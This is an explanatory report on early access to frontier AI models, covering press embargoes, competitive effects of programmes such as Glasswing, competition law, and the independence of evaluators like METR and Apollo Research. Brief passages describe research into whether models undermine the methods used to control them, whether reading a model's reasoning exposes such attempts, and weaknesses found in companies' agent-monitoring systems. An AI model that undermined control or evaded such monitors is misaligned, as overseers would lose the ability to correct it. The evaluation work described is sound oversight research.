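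Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* contrasts early reviewers' enthusiasm for GPT-5 with the public's underwhelmed response. It notes that GPT-5 performed about the same as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on several coding benchmarks, and significantly worse than xAI's Grok 4 on a test of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The difference in reception doesn't prove that OpenAI's terms affected the reviews. OpenAI may have picked people who were likely to enjoy the model, or the experts it invited may have given the model tasks that suited it unusually well.

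Reviewers with early access may also have tested a slightly different model from the one released. Willison now prefers to write about products that anyone can use, because some previews didn't match the later release. A journal article can change before publication too, but reporters normally receive a version that is close to final.

An NDA may also work like a close-hold embargo, even if the developer doesn't intend it to. A reviewer who must keep a model's existence secret can't ask a biologist or lawyer whether its answers are any good. The GPT-5 guests could presumably discuss the model with one another, but OpenAI had chosen all of them.

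The public can correct a misleading review of a generally released model within hours, as happened with GPT-5, but it can't do that for a restricted model such as Mythos Preview. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic at first made the model's users sign confidentiality agreements that kept them from sharing their findings, and later loosened these. Secrecy makes sense for an unfixed software flaw, but it is harder to justify for a partner's opinion of how well the model works, because outsiders had no other way to check Anthropic's description.

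### Limits on time and limits on speech

An embargo that only sets a publication time leaves reporters free to consult experts beforehand and to write whatever they like afterwards. Some agreements that people call embargoes also restrict one or both of these freedoms.

| Arrangement | When could recipients speak? | Could they consult outsiders first? | Could the source limit what they said? |
|---|---|---|---|
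| Ordinary journal embargo | At a fixed time | Yes, if the outsiders kept the secret | No |
| FDA briefing, April 2014 | At a fixed time | No | Not formally, but it could exclude reporters from later briefings |
| Sora early access, 2024 | No fixed date | Not public | Yes, artists needed approval to share videos |
| GPT-5 preview, 2025 | After the announcement | Not public | Not public |
| Mythos Preview, at first | No fixed date | Not public | Yes, users could not share findings |

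A company can use the timing of an embargo to avoid criticism. If a video game company makes reviewers wait until after the game goes on sale, even harsh reviews will come too late for the first buyers. An embargo on an AI model avoids this problem if it ends at or before general release.

Developers could publish their standard terms for reviewers without revealing anything about an unreleased model. Until they do, reviewers can state in a sentence who paid them, whether they could consult anyone and whether the developer saw the review before publication. If an NDA forbids that, a reviewer can decline the preview and test the model on launch day.

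## Does early access give some companies an unfair advantage?

Early access gives some companies an advantage, but nobody has measured how much they gain or how much others lose. Critics make four complaints. A company that gets a model early can pull ahead of rivals in its own market. Large AI developers know unpublished federal rules that small ones don't. American companies and agencies tend to get models before foreign ones. A developer can favour ordinary customers over those that compete with it. There is good evidence that all four kinds of unequal treatment happen, but much less evidence that they have done lasting harm.

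### What a few weeks are worth

Most early access periods have lasted between about two and twelve weeks. Early access lasted about two weeks for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and about twelve for the first Glasswing partners.

These periods are long compared with the pace of the field. In November 2026 the benchmark firm Artificial Analysis noted that Google had released four models in seven weeks, or about one every two weeks. A company that waited thirteen days for Carbon was therefore about one Google release behind. This exaggerates the disadvantage, because a new model isn't always much better than the last.

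A more useful measure is how soon an excluded company could get an equivalent model elsewhere. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Two weeks of early access is about 15% of that gap, and twelve weeks is more than 90%. The research group Epoch AI put the gap for hacking ability higher, at six to seven months, in October, so a security firm left out of Glasswing couldn't expect an equivalent open model before the early period ended.

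The value of early access also depends on what a company does with it. Suppose a new model makes a firm's programmers 20% faster. In thirteen days of early access, they do an extra 2.6 days' work. When a rival gets the model, both firms work at the same speed again and the gap stays at 2.6 days, which would rarely make a decisive difference. Twelve weeks of early access would be worth about 17 days' work, which might be enough to launch a feature before a competitor.

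A few days of early access can matter much more when a company benefits from being first. It may find a flaw before an attacker does, or sign a three-year contract while its rival is still waiting for the model. An app that offers a new model on launch day gets publicity and may attract users who never switch back. But a law firm that uses the model to summarise documents loses little by starting two weeks late.

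*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) argues that small leads in time compound quickly into lasting control of a market. The figures it cites from the investment firm Menlo Ventures give some reason to doubt this. OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on access to models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic led with 40%. Still, OpenAI could survive losing its lead, while a startup that loses its users during a competitor's head start may not last long enough to win them back.

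### Security firms and banks

Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, argues that Glasswing let its partners secure their products before their rivals could. Google could repair its browser and CrowdStrike could use the model, while smaller competitors had to wait. Once everyone, including attackers, had a similar model, those competitors' products would have more unfixed flaws than the partners' products. This is a good argument because the disadvantage could continue after general release.

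Browsers are a poor example of this unfair advantage, though. Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, also had access to Mythos Preview and used it to fix Firefox. Several smaller browsers, such as Brave and Opera, use the same open-source code as Chrome, so they can adopt many of Google's fixes.

The case is stronger for security vendors. On 13 May Palo Alto Networks, a launch partner, disclosed 26 vulnerabilities covering 75 defects. It usually discloses fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. A competitor without the model presumably could not search its own products as thoroughly. It is much less clear that Palo Alto won any customers this way, and disclosing 26 vulnerabilities may have deterred some.

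Share prices are weak evidence that investors valued membership. When security stocks fell on 9 April, the partners Palo Alto and CrowdStrike lost less than Zscaler, which was not a launch partner. But this compares only three companies on one day, and many other things could explain the difference.

Large banks got access well before small ones. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. By 8 June, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America had also indicated that they had access to Mythos, according to a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026). Community banks had to rely on their trade association, ICBA (2026), which wrote in April that it was raising their concerns with Glasswing members.

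This gap probably matters more for safety than for competition, since few people choose a bank by the quality of its code. Anthropic's confidentiality agreement widened the gap for about six weeks. A large bank that found a security flaw in widely used software could presumably report it to the software's maker, but it apparently could not warn a small bank using the same program. In mid-May Anthropic allowed partners to share their findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had been pressing for this change.

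Access has widened since then. The regional bank Fifth Third was invited, according to Tearsheet's *What Fifth Third’s invitation to Project Glasswing says about the bank’s role* (2026). SonicWall, a security vendor that reaches small and medium-sized businesses through more than 17,000 partners, also joined. Since October, any qualified company has been able to apply for the current Mythos model, so the complaint is now mainly about the companies that had to wait in the spring.

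### Developers who know the federal rules

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when the White House went through its unpublished framework in August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's conversations generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

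Knowing the rules has practical value because a review takes developers' time and money, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out. A company that knows what officials want can finish the model in time, prepare a secure place to keep it and plan the launch around a review of up to 30 days, while one that finds out at the last minute could lose a month. Google would release about two models in that time at its autumn pace.

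In September, a coalition ranging from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to Public Citizen, on the left, asked President Trump to publish the framework. In a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the coalition accepted that officials may need to withhold some parts. But it warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", meaning that the companies under review could shape the review to suit themselves. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complained that there was ["no visibility"](AI Now Institute) into who was helping to shape the framework.

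None of the signatories appears to be an AI developer, and the letter does not name any developer that has lost money or delayed a launch. The number of companies at risk may also be small, since few small developers build the kind of model the framework reportedly covers.

It isn't obvious whether developers of open models gain or lose from being outside the review. Avoiding it could help them catch up. But Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that others don't know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. The fear will prove justified if government agencies or banks start to require reviewed models in their contracts. RUSI suggests that a close early-access relationship with the US government could also help a developer win public contracts.

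This would be the easiest of the four problems to fix, because officials could brief small developers on the procedure without revealing what is in the classified tests.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

European governments had good reason to want Mythos Preview, because it had found flaws in software that their banks and public services used. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access. In late May, European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

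Anthropic agreed in June to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA got access only in September, to Mythos 5 but not the newer version 5.1, although some reports in June had given the impression that it already had the model. Its access came five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The US National Security Agency had been using the model since April.

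OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra before it got Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release. Being outside the US therefore doesn't always mean a long wait, and much depends on the developer.

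Sometimes the developer isn't free to choose who gets access. A letter from the Office of Representative Latta cites an April report in The Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. After the Commerce Department's export order in June, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not let the other G7 countries regain access to Mythos 5. American trusted partners began to regain access on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls completely.

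Four days is a small commercial advantage. American firms may have gained a few weeks on foreign competitors, but the episode may also have reduced trust in them and given other countries a reason to stop buying from them. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators warned that foreign customers might switch to Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones without notice. The senators noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June order, but did not show that the order caused the rise. RUSI notes that a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British model, and that Singapore is building its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen.

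### Windsurf, Cursor and Figma

The clearest case of a developer restricting a potential competitor comes from 2025. Windsurf made a programming tool that let users choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for its Claude 3.x models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, by its own account in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

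Windsurf had already missed the launch of Claude 4 on 22 May. The American Bazaar reports that Windsurf's competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access that day. Windsurf's users could still get Claude Sonnet 4, but only with their own Anthropic key, which meant another account and bill.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The timing suggests that Windsurf's ownership mattered more than capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition announced on 14 July that it was buying Windsurf. Two days later, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, almost eight weeks after the model's launch.

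Anthropic had an ordinary business reason not to supply its main competitor, but OpenAI never owned Windsurf. Some frustrated users left for other tools, according to press reports cited by Ramzanali and Rajan. Nobody has published a count, and the failed sale and the departure of Windsurf's chief executive for Google must have driven some away too.

OpenAI gave Cursor much more warning in 2026, after SpaceX, which also owns the Grok developer xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later, and would not give it any new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. This objection was more specific than Anthropic's objection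 to Windsurf. The damage to Cursor was probably limited, since OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its user traffic.

A developer can also give a competitor a worse product instead of cutting off its access. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it quietly gave weaker performance to customers who used it to build their own AI systems. After complaints, it promised to make these restrictions visible, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that the official purpose was to keep foreign adversaries and rival labs from using Claude to improve their own technology, but that some developers suspected Anthropic wanted to protect its own products. The secrecy was the worst part, because a customer that doesn't know it has a weaker model may blame its own engineers instead of buying another model.

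Even invited partners can end up worse off. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to partner on Claude Design some weeks before it launched. Shortly before the release, Anthropic added so many features that the tool competed directly with their products. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, later said Anthropic had been "not consistently candid".

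However, developers sometimes give competitors early access. Google and Microsoft, which make their own models, were both in the first Glasswing group. Harvey got Claude Opus 4.6 early even though OpenAI's startup fund had invested in the company.

### What competition law says

American companies can usually choose their customers. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) explains the main exception, under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. A dominant company may break the law if its refusal to deal with rivals keeps them from competing effectively. According to the article, such cases typically involve an important technology that the rivals need, and a court can order the company to supply it.

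Windsurf would have had trouble winning a case like this. Anthropic had about 40% of the market, and American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half. Windsurf could also buy models from OpenAI and Google. Its one advantage would have been that Anthropic had ended an existing arrangement. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had stopped offering a joint ticket with its smaller rival. But in *Trinko* (2004), the court described that decision as close to the limit of what the law covers.

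If a court decided that models with Mythos Preview's hacking ability were a separate market, Anthropic might have had almost all of that market in April. But monopoly power normally has to last, and Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone nine weeks later.

Singh bases her warning about Glasswing on a different part of the Sherman Act, Section 1, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who jointly refuse to deal with another company can violate Section 1 even if none of them is dominant. She is right that Glasswing brought competitors together to share information, but as far as anyone outside knows, Anthropic chose the members itself. Her case would be much stronger if, for example, CrowdStrike had asked Anthropic to keep a smaller security firm out. Sharing information about software flaws is also less suspicious than sharing prices, and American antitrust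 authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

Singh suggests that Anthropic could have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials state whether they intend to challenge a plan. The department wrote several quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. A letter could have limited how long the exclusive access lasted and what partners could do with the model. Asking for one seems a sensible precaution even if Glasswing was legal.

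An excluded customer has a somewhat better chance under EU law. Article 102 of the EU treaty bans dominant companies from abusing their position, for instance by giving similar customers unequal terms that put some at a competitive disadvantage. In 2021 an EU court largely upheld a decision against Google for showing rival shopping services less favourably than its own. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court ruled that a dominant company may have to let a competitor onto a platform it built for outside apps, even if the competitor could survive without access. A developer that sells access to its model might be in a similar position, but a customer would first have to prove that the developer was dominant.

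Newer European rules don't fill the gap. The Digital Markets Act bars certain large platforms from favouring their own services, but the Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). The EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a supplier but not those whose supplier drops them, as *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (The Next Web, 2026) points out.

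No competition authority is publicly known to have brought a case over early access to a model, though authorities have studied the wider market. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve its partner, an AI developer. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, Barnett (2026) criticises American, European and British authorities for investigating AI companies before anyone could identify significant harm to competition.

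Ramzanali and Rajan instead want a new rule that would bar developers from unreasonably discriminating among similar customers in access, price, speed or quality. Developers could still offer different tiers and refuse dangerous customers. Deciding which customers are similar would be difficult. Anthropic could probably still give Mythos to a company that writes software for power grids before giving it to a games studio. It would have more trouble explaining why Cursor got Claude 4 on launch day and Windsurf didn't.

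### Reasons to let some companies go first

Developers have a good security reason to limit early access, since defenders need a head start on attackers. Even some people who wanted access accepted this. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get Mythos but that it was "right that access is limited for now", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

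This argument is less persuasive when a security programme also gives participants a general advantage, as Daybreak did with GPT-6 Astra. Glasswing's rule that launch partners could use Mythos Preview only for defensive work was fairer to their competitors, if Anthropic enforced it.

Developers also have limited computing capacity and can't check thousands of applicants at once. These limits explain why a developer must leave some companies out, but not why it should exclude a competitor's future subsidiary or put large companies ahead of small ones. A developer with room for 50 companies could reserve ten places for small firms without using more computing capacity, though it might have to spend more on vetting and support.

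Outsiders benefit from partners' work. Every Firefox user got Mozilla's repairs, and a small bank is safer when the maker of its software fixes a security flaw. But these benefits depend on someone having time to write and install the repairs. The security vendor SecurityPal (2026) wrote in June that Oracle was repairing its own flaws several times faster than before, whereas Glasswing's discoveries in open-source software had led to only 75 fixes. SecurityPal concludes that well-staffed companies gain most. If that is right, earlier access would do little for a volunteer project unless it came with money or programmers.

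### What would count as evidence of harm

An economist could test whether partners gained at their rivals' expense by comparing companies that joined Glasswing in April with similar ones that joined in June. If the April group had won more customers or suffered fewer break-ins by the autumn, and the two groups had been doing equally well before, early access would be a likely cause. Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because Anthropic picked many large, well-resourced companies that might have done better anyway.

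Checking the other complaints would require different records. A list of when each large customer first got each new model, who owns that customer and how much it spends would show whether developers make competitors wait longer. For the federal framework, it would help to compare how long reviews take and how many launches they delay for companies that attended the briefings and companies that didn't. European agencies could count the serious flaws that remained unfixed in their systems while ENISA waited, and check whether attackers used any of them.

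Nobody appears to have published these comparisons. Developers and the White House hold most of the data, and neither has released a full list of who got which model and when. When a developer has too few places, it could produce much better evidence by drawing lots among equally qualified applicants. The losers would then differ from the winners only by chance, and they would at least know that nobody had excluded them on purpose.

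## Can evaluators who depend on early access stay independent?

Outside evaluators can stay honest while depending on a developer for early access. METR, for example, has publicly criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the developer usually decides what evaluators may examine and how much of the evidence the public sees, and no private evaluator has a legal right to either.

### How an honest evaluation can be biased

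A developer can influence the result of an evaluation by choosing the evaluator. Suppose ten equally competent evaluators would reach different conclusions about the same model because the evidence is hard to interpret. If the developer has read their past work and invites the most optimistic one, the public gets an unusually favourable report, even though the evaluator wrote it honestly.

Short tests also make favourable results more likely, because evaluators have less time to find faults. Suppose a fault turns up on average once in 20 days of testing. An evaluator with five days has about a 22% chance of seeing it, and one with 60 days has about a 95% chance. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two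 months into testing.

A developer can give evaluators more time by letting them start on an unfinished version of a model, but the results may not apply to the finished one. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that evaluators of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Giving evaluators both is better, provided they have time to repeat their main tests on the final version.

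The scope of the work also limits what an evaluator can find. An evaluator hired to test whether a model can help make a virus won't learn much about whether it deceives its users. The developer may also have a redaction right, a contractual power to remove passages from the evaluator's report. And an evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, much as stock analysts did with company managers who could choose whom to brief.

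### METR's access to Anthropic

METR currently has some of the best terms of any outside evaluator. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six people got company computers, a place to work and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

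Giving up the veto is a real concession. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older terms, which let Anthropic block METR's review entirely or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Still, a veto makes every published review less informative, because readers can't know how many unfavourable ones were blocked.

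Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it for money or for their operations. METR easily meets the financial requirements. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, only access and free tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Operational independence is harder for evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices and on its computers.

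Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture is an odd choice by Anthropic's own standard because the two companies are business partners. In December 2025 they announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude. An unfavourable finding could be awkward for the people selling Claude to Accenture's clients, though the partnership doesn't make Accenture's findings wrong.

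### OpenAI's four assessors

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would also host evaluators with employee-level access. Two months later the company announced a narrower programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each investigate an agreed topic. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. The programme also has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods, which normally stop people from going straight from assessing a company to working for it.

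Apollo Research has the most ambitious project of those described in detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months inside OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. They planned to look at training, tests and the models OpenAI's own staff use, and to check whether anyone reading a model's written reasoning would notice such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff are reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

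Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. If Meinke is right, Apollo has lost most of the project it announced in November. But who has broken the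 agreement depends on its wording, and the full text isn't public.

The public heard about this less than three weeks into the pilot. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, because it had agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This right doesn't give Apollo more access, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow study as a broad one. Readers of the final report will also know what Apollo couldn't examine.

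### The British and American institutes

Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they still need their cooperation. Britain's published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and general, and they don't guarantee UK AISI a set number of days with each model. The institute's results often first become public in the developer's system card, as with GPT-5.6, so the developer chooses much of the surrounding text.

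The American institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to receive major new models before and after release. Late that year, it and its British counterpart published joint test results for a model from each company. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays this claim from another outlet, which cited several people familiar with the matter. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), later reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. So publication did stop, but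 the evidence that the administration ordered it comes from unnamed sources.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Since June, the White House has helped to decide which companies get models early. If it also supervises the testers, an official who wants a launch to go ahead or be delayed may be able to put pressure on them.

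| Evaluator | Can the developer veto a report? | What can it redact? | Can it delay publication? | Who pays? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, review published 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part; it redacted nothing | Yes, through the veto | METR's donors | One internal Anthropic report |
| METR, assessment published 5 November 2026 | No | Any non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did | While it reviews the text | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied tokens | The pace of Anthropic's research |
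| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Confidential information | It can request a delay | METR takes no payment | One agreed topic each |
| UK AISI | Not public | Not public | Not public | The British government | Agreed with each developer |
| CAISSI | The centre has stopped publishing | Does not arise | Does not arise | The US government | Agreed with each developer |

### METR's findings about Anthropic

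METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the best test so far of these terms. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, which isn't much to examine a company of Anthropic's size.

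They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple had been as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving and details of what was holding its research back. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers speed up.

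That reason is plausible. A competitor could use an estimate of how much a new training method helps to decide whether to copy it, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should welcome keeping that information from competitors. But the redacted passages could also have been embarrassing to Anthropic, and only METR and Anthropic know whether they were. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

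Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. Otherwise they can't tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, and a company can get away with hiring the friendly one. By that standard the November assessment is a partial failure, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. One remedy that wouldn't reveal anything to competitors would be to let a second evaluator, chosen by somebody else, read the redacted evidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusion.

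Anthropic also narrowed the work partway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached a conclusion. Dropping part of an evaluation is a more effective way to avoid a bad result than redaction, because it leaves no finding to redact. The public knows about the change only because METR disclosed it.

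The access did, however, give METR useful information missing from Anthropic's public risk report. In that report, published in August, the company said AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. "Less than two" was therefore accurate but misleading, since nobody could have confidently measured the difference between 1.97 and 2.

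METR published this criticism the same day as the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it found that the previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the risk.

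Five months after the May review, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is good evidence that a developer doesn't always punish criticism. But it is only one case, and METR is unusually prominent, so dropping it would have attracted attention. A small laboratory that lost its access after a critical report might struggle to get anyone to notice.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

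Evaluators learn a lot from a company's staff, who know which tests went badly and which questions to ask. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

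The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it a document he wasn't allowed to share, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge. Either way, the remaining staff have learned that they might lose their jobs over a mistake in dealing with METR, and some will presumably say less.

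OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors, published five weeks later, include a section on discussions with employees. Written rules are a sensible response if they state clearly what staff may say without permission. If every conversation needs approval, evaluators will mostly hear what managers want them to hear.

### Is METR too close to the companies?

Some critics think METR could never be a proper check on Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and close personal ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

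The point about authority is hard to rebut. A bank can't dismiss its examiners or choose which records they inspect, because their powers come from the law. Anthropic could do both to METR, and it did drop the check on computing power.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. Accountants look less independent when it comes to money, though, because the companies they audit pay them.

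Job offers are probably a more common source of influence than friendship. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had been discussing a job there, got an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. In such a small field, developers would like to hire many of the good evaluators, and they can usually pay far more than a nonprofit can. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year after assessing it would help, though it might also put some people off becoming evaluators.

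None of this proves that METR has softened a conclusion, and its record suggests it hasn't. In 2026 it published separate accounts of how its staff found weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. An evaluator under the companies' influence would have been unlikely to publish those. Similar ties could matter more at a future evaluator that is less determined to publish criticism.

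### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

The benchmarks used to compare models have had similar problems. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that it kept unpublished to stop developers from training models on the answers. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

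Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about this. An Epoch director said the contract had prevented the group from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't get.

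There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated, but it could have benefited from the problems without breaking the agreement, for instance by using them to compare training methods. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had probably used more computing power for its own test, and the two tests used different versions of the model and of the problem set, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI did anything improper. Still, anyone who bought access to o3 because of the 25% figure got a model that scored much lower on Epoch's test.

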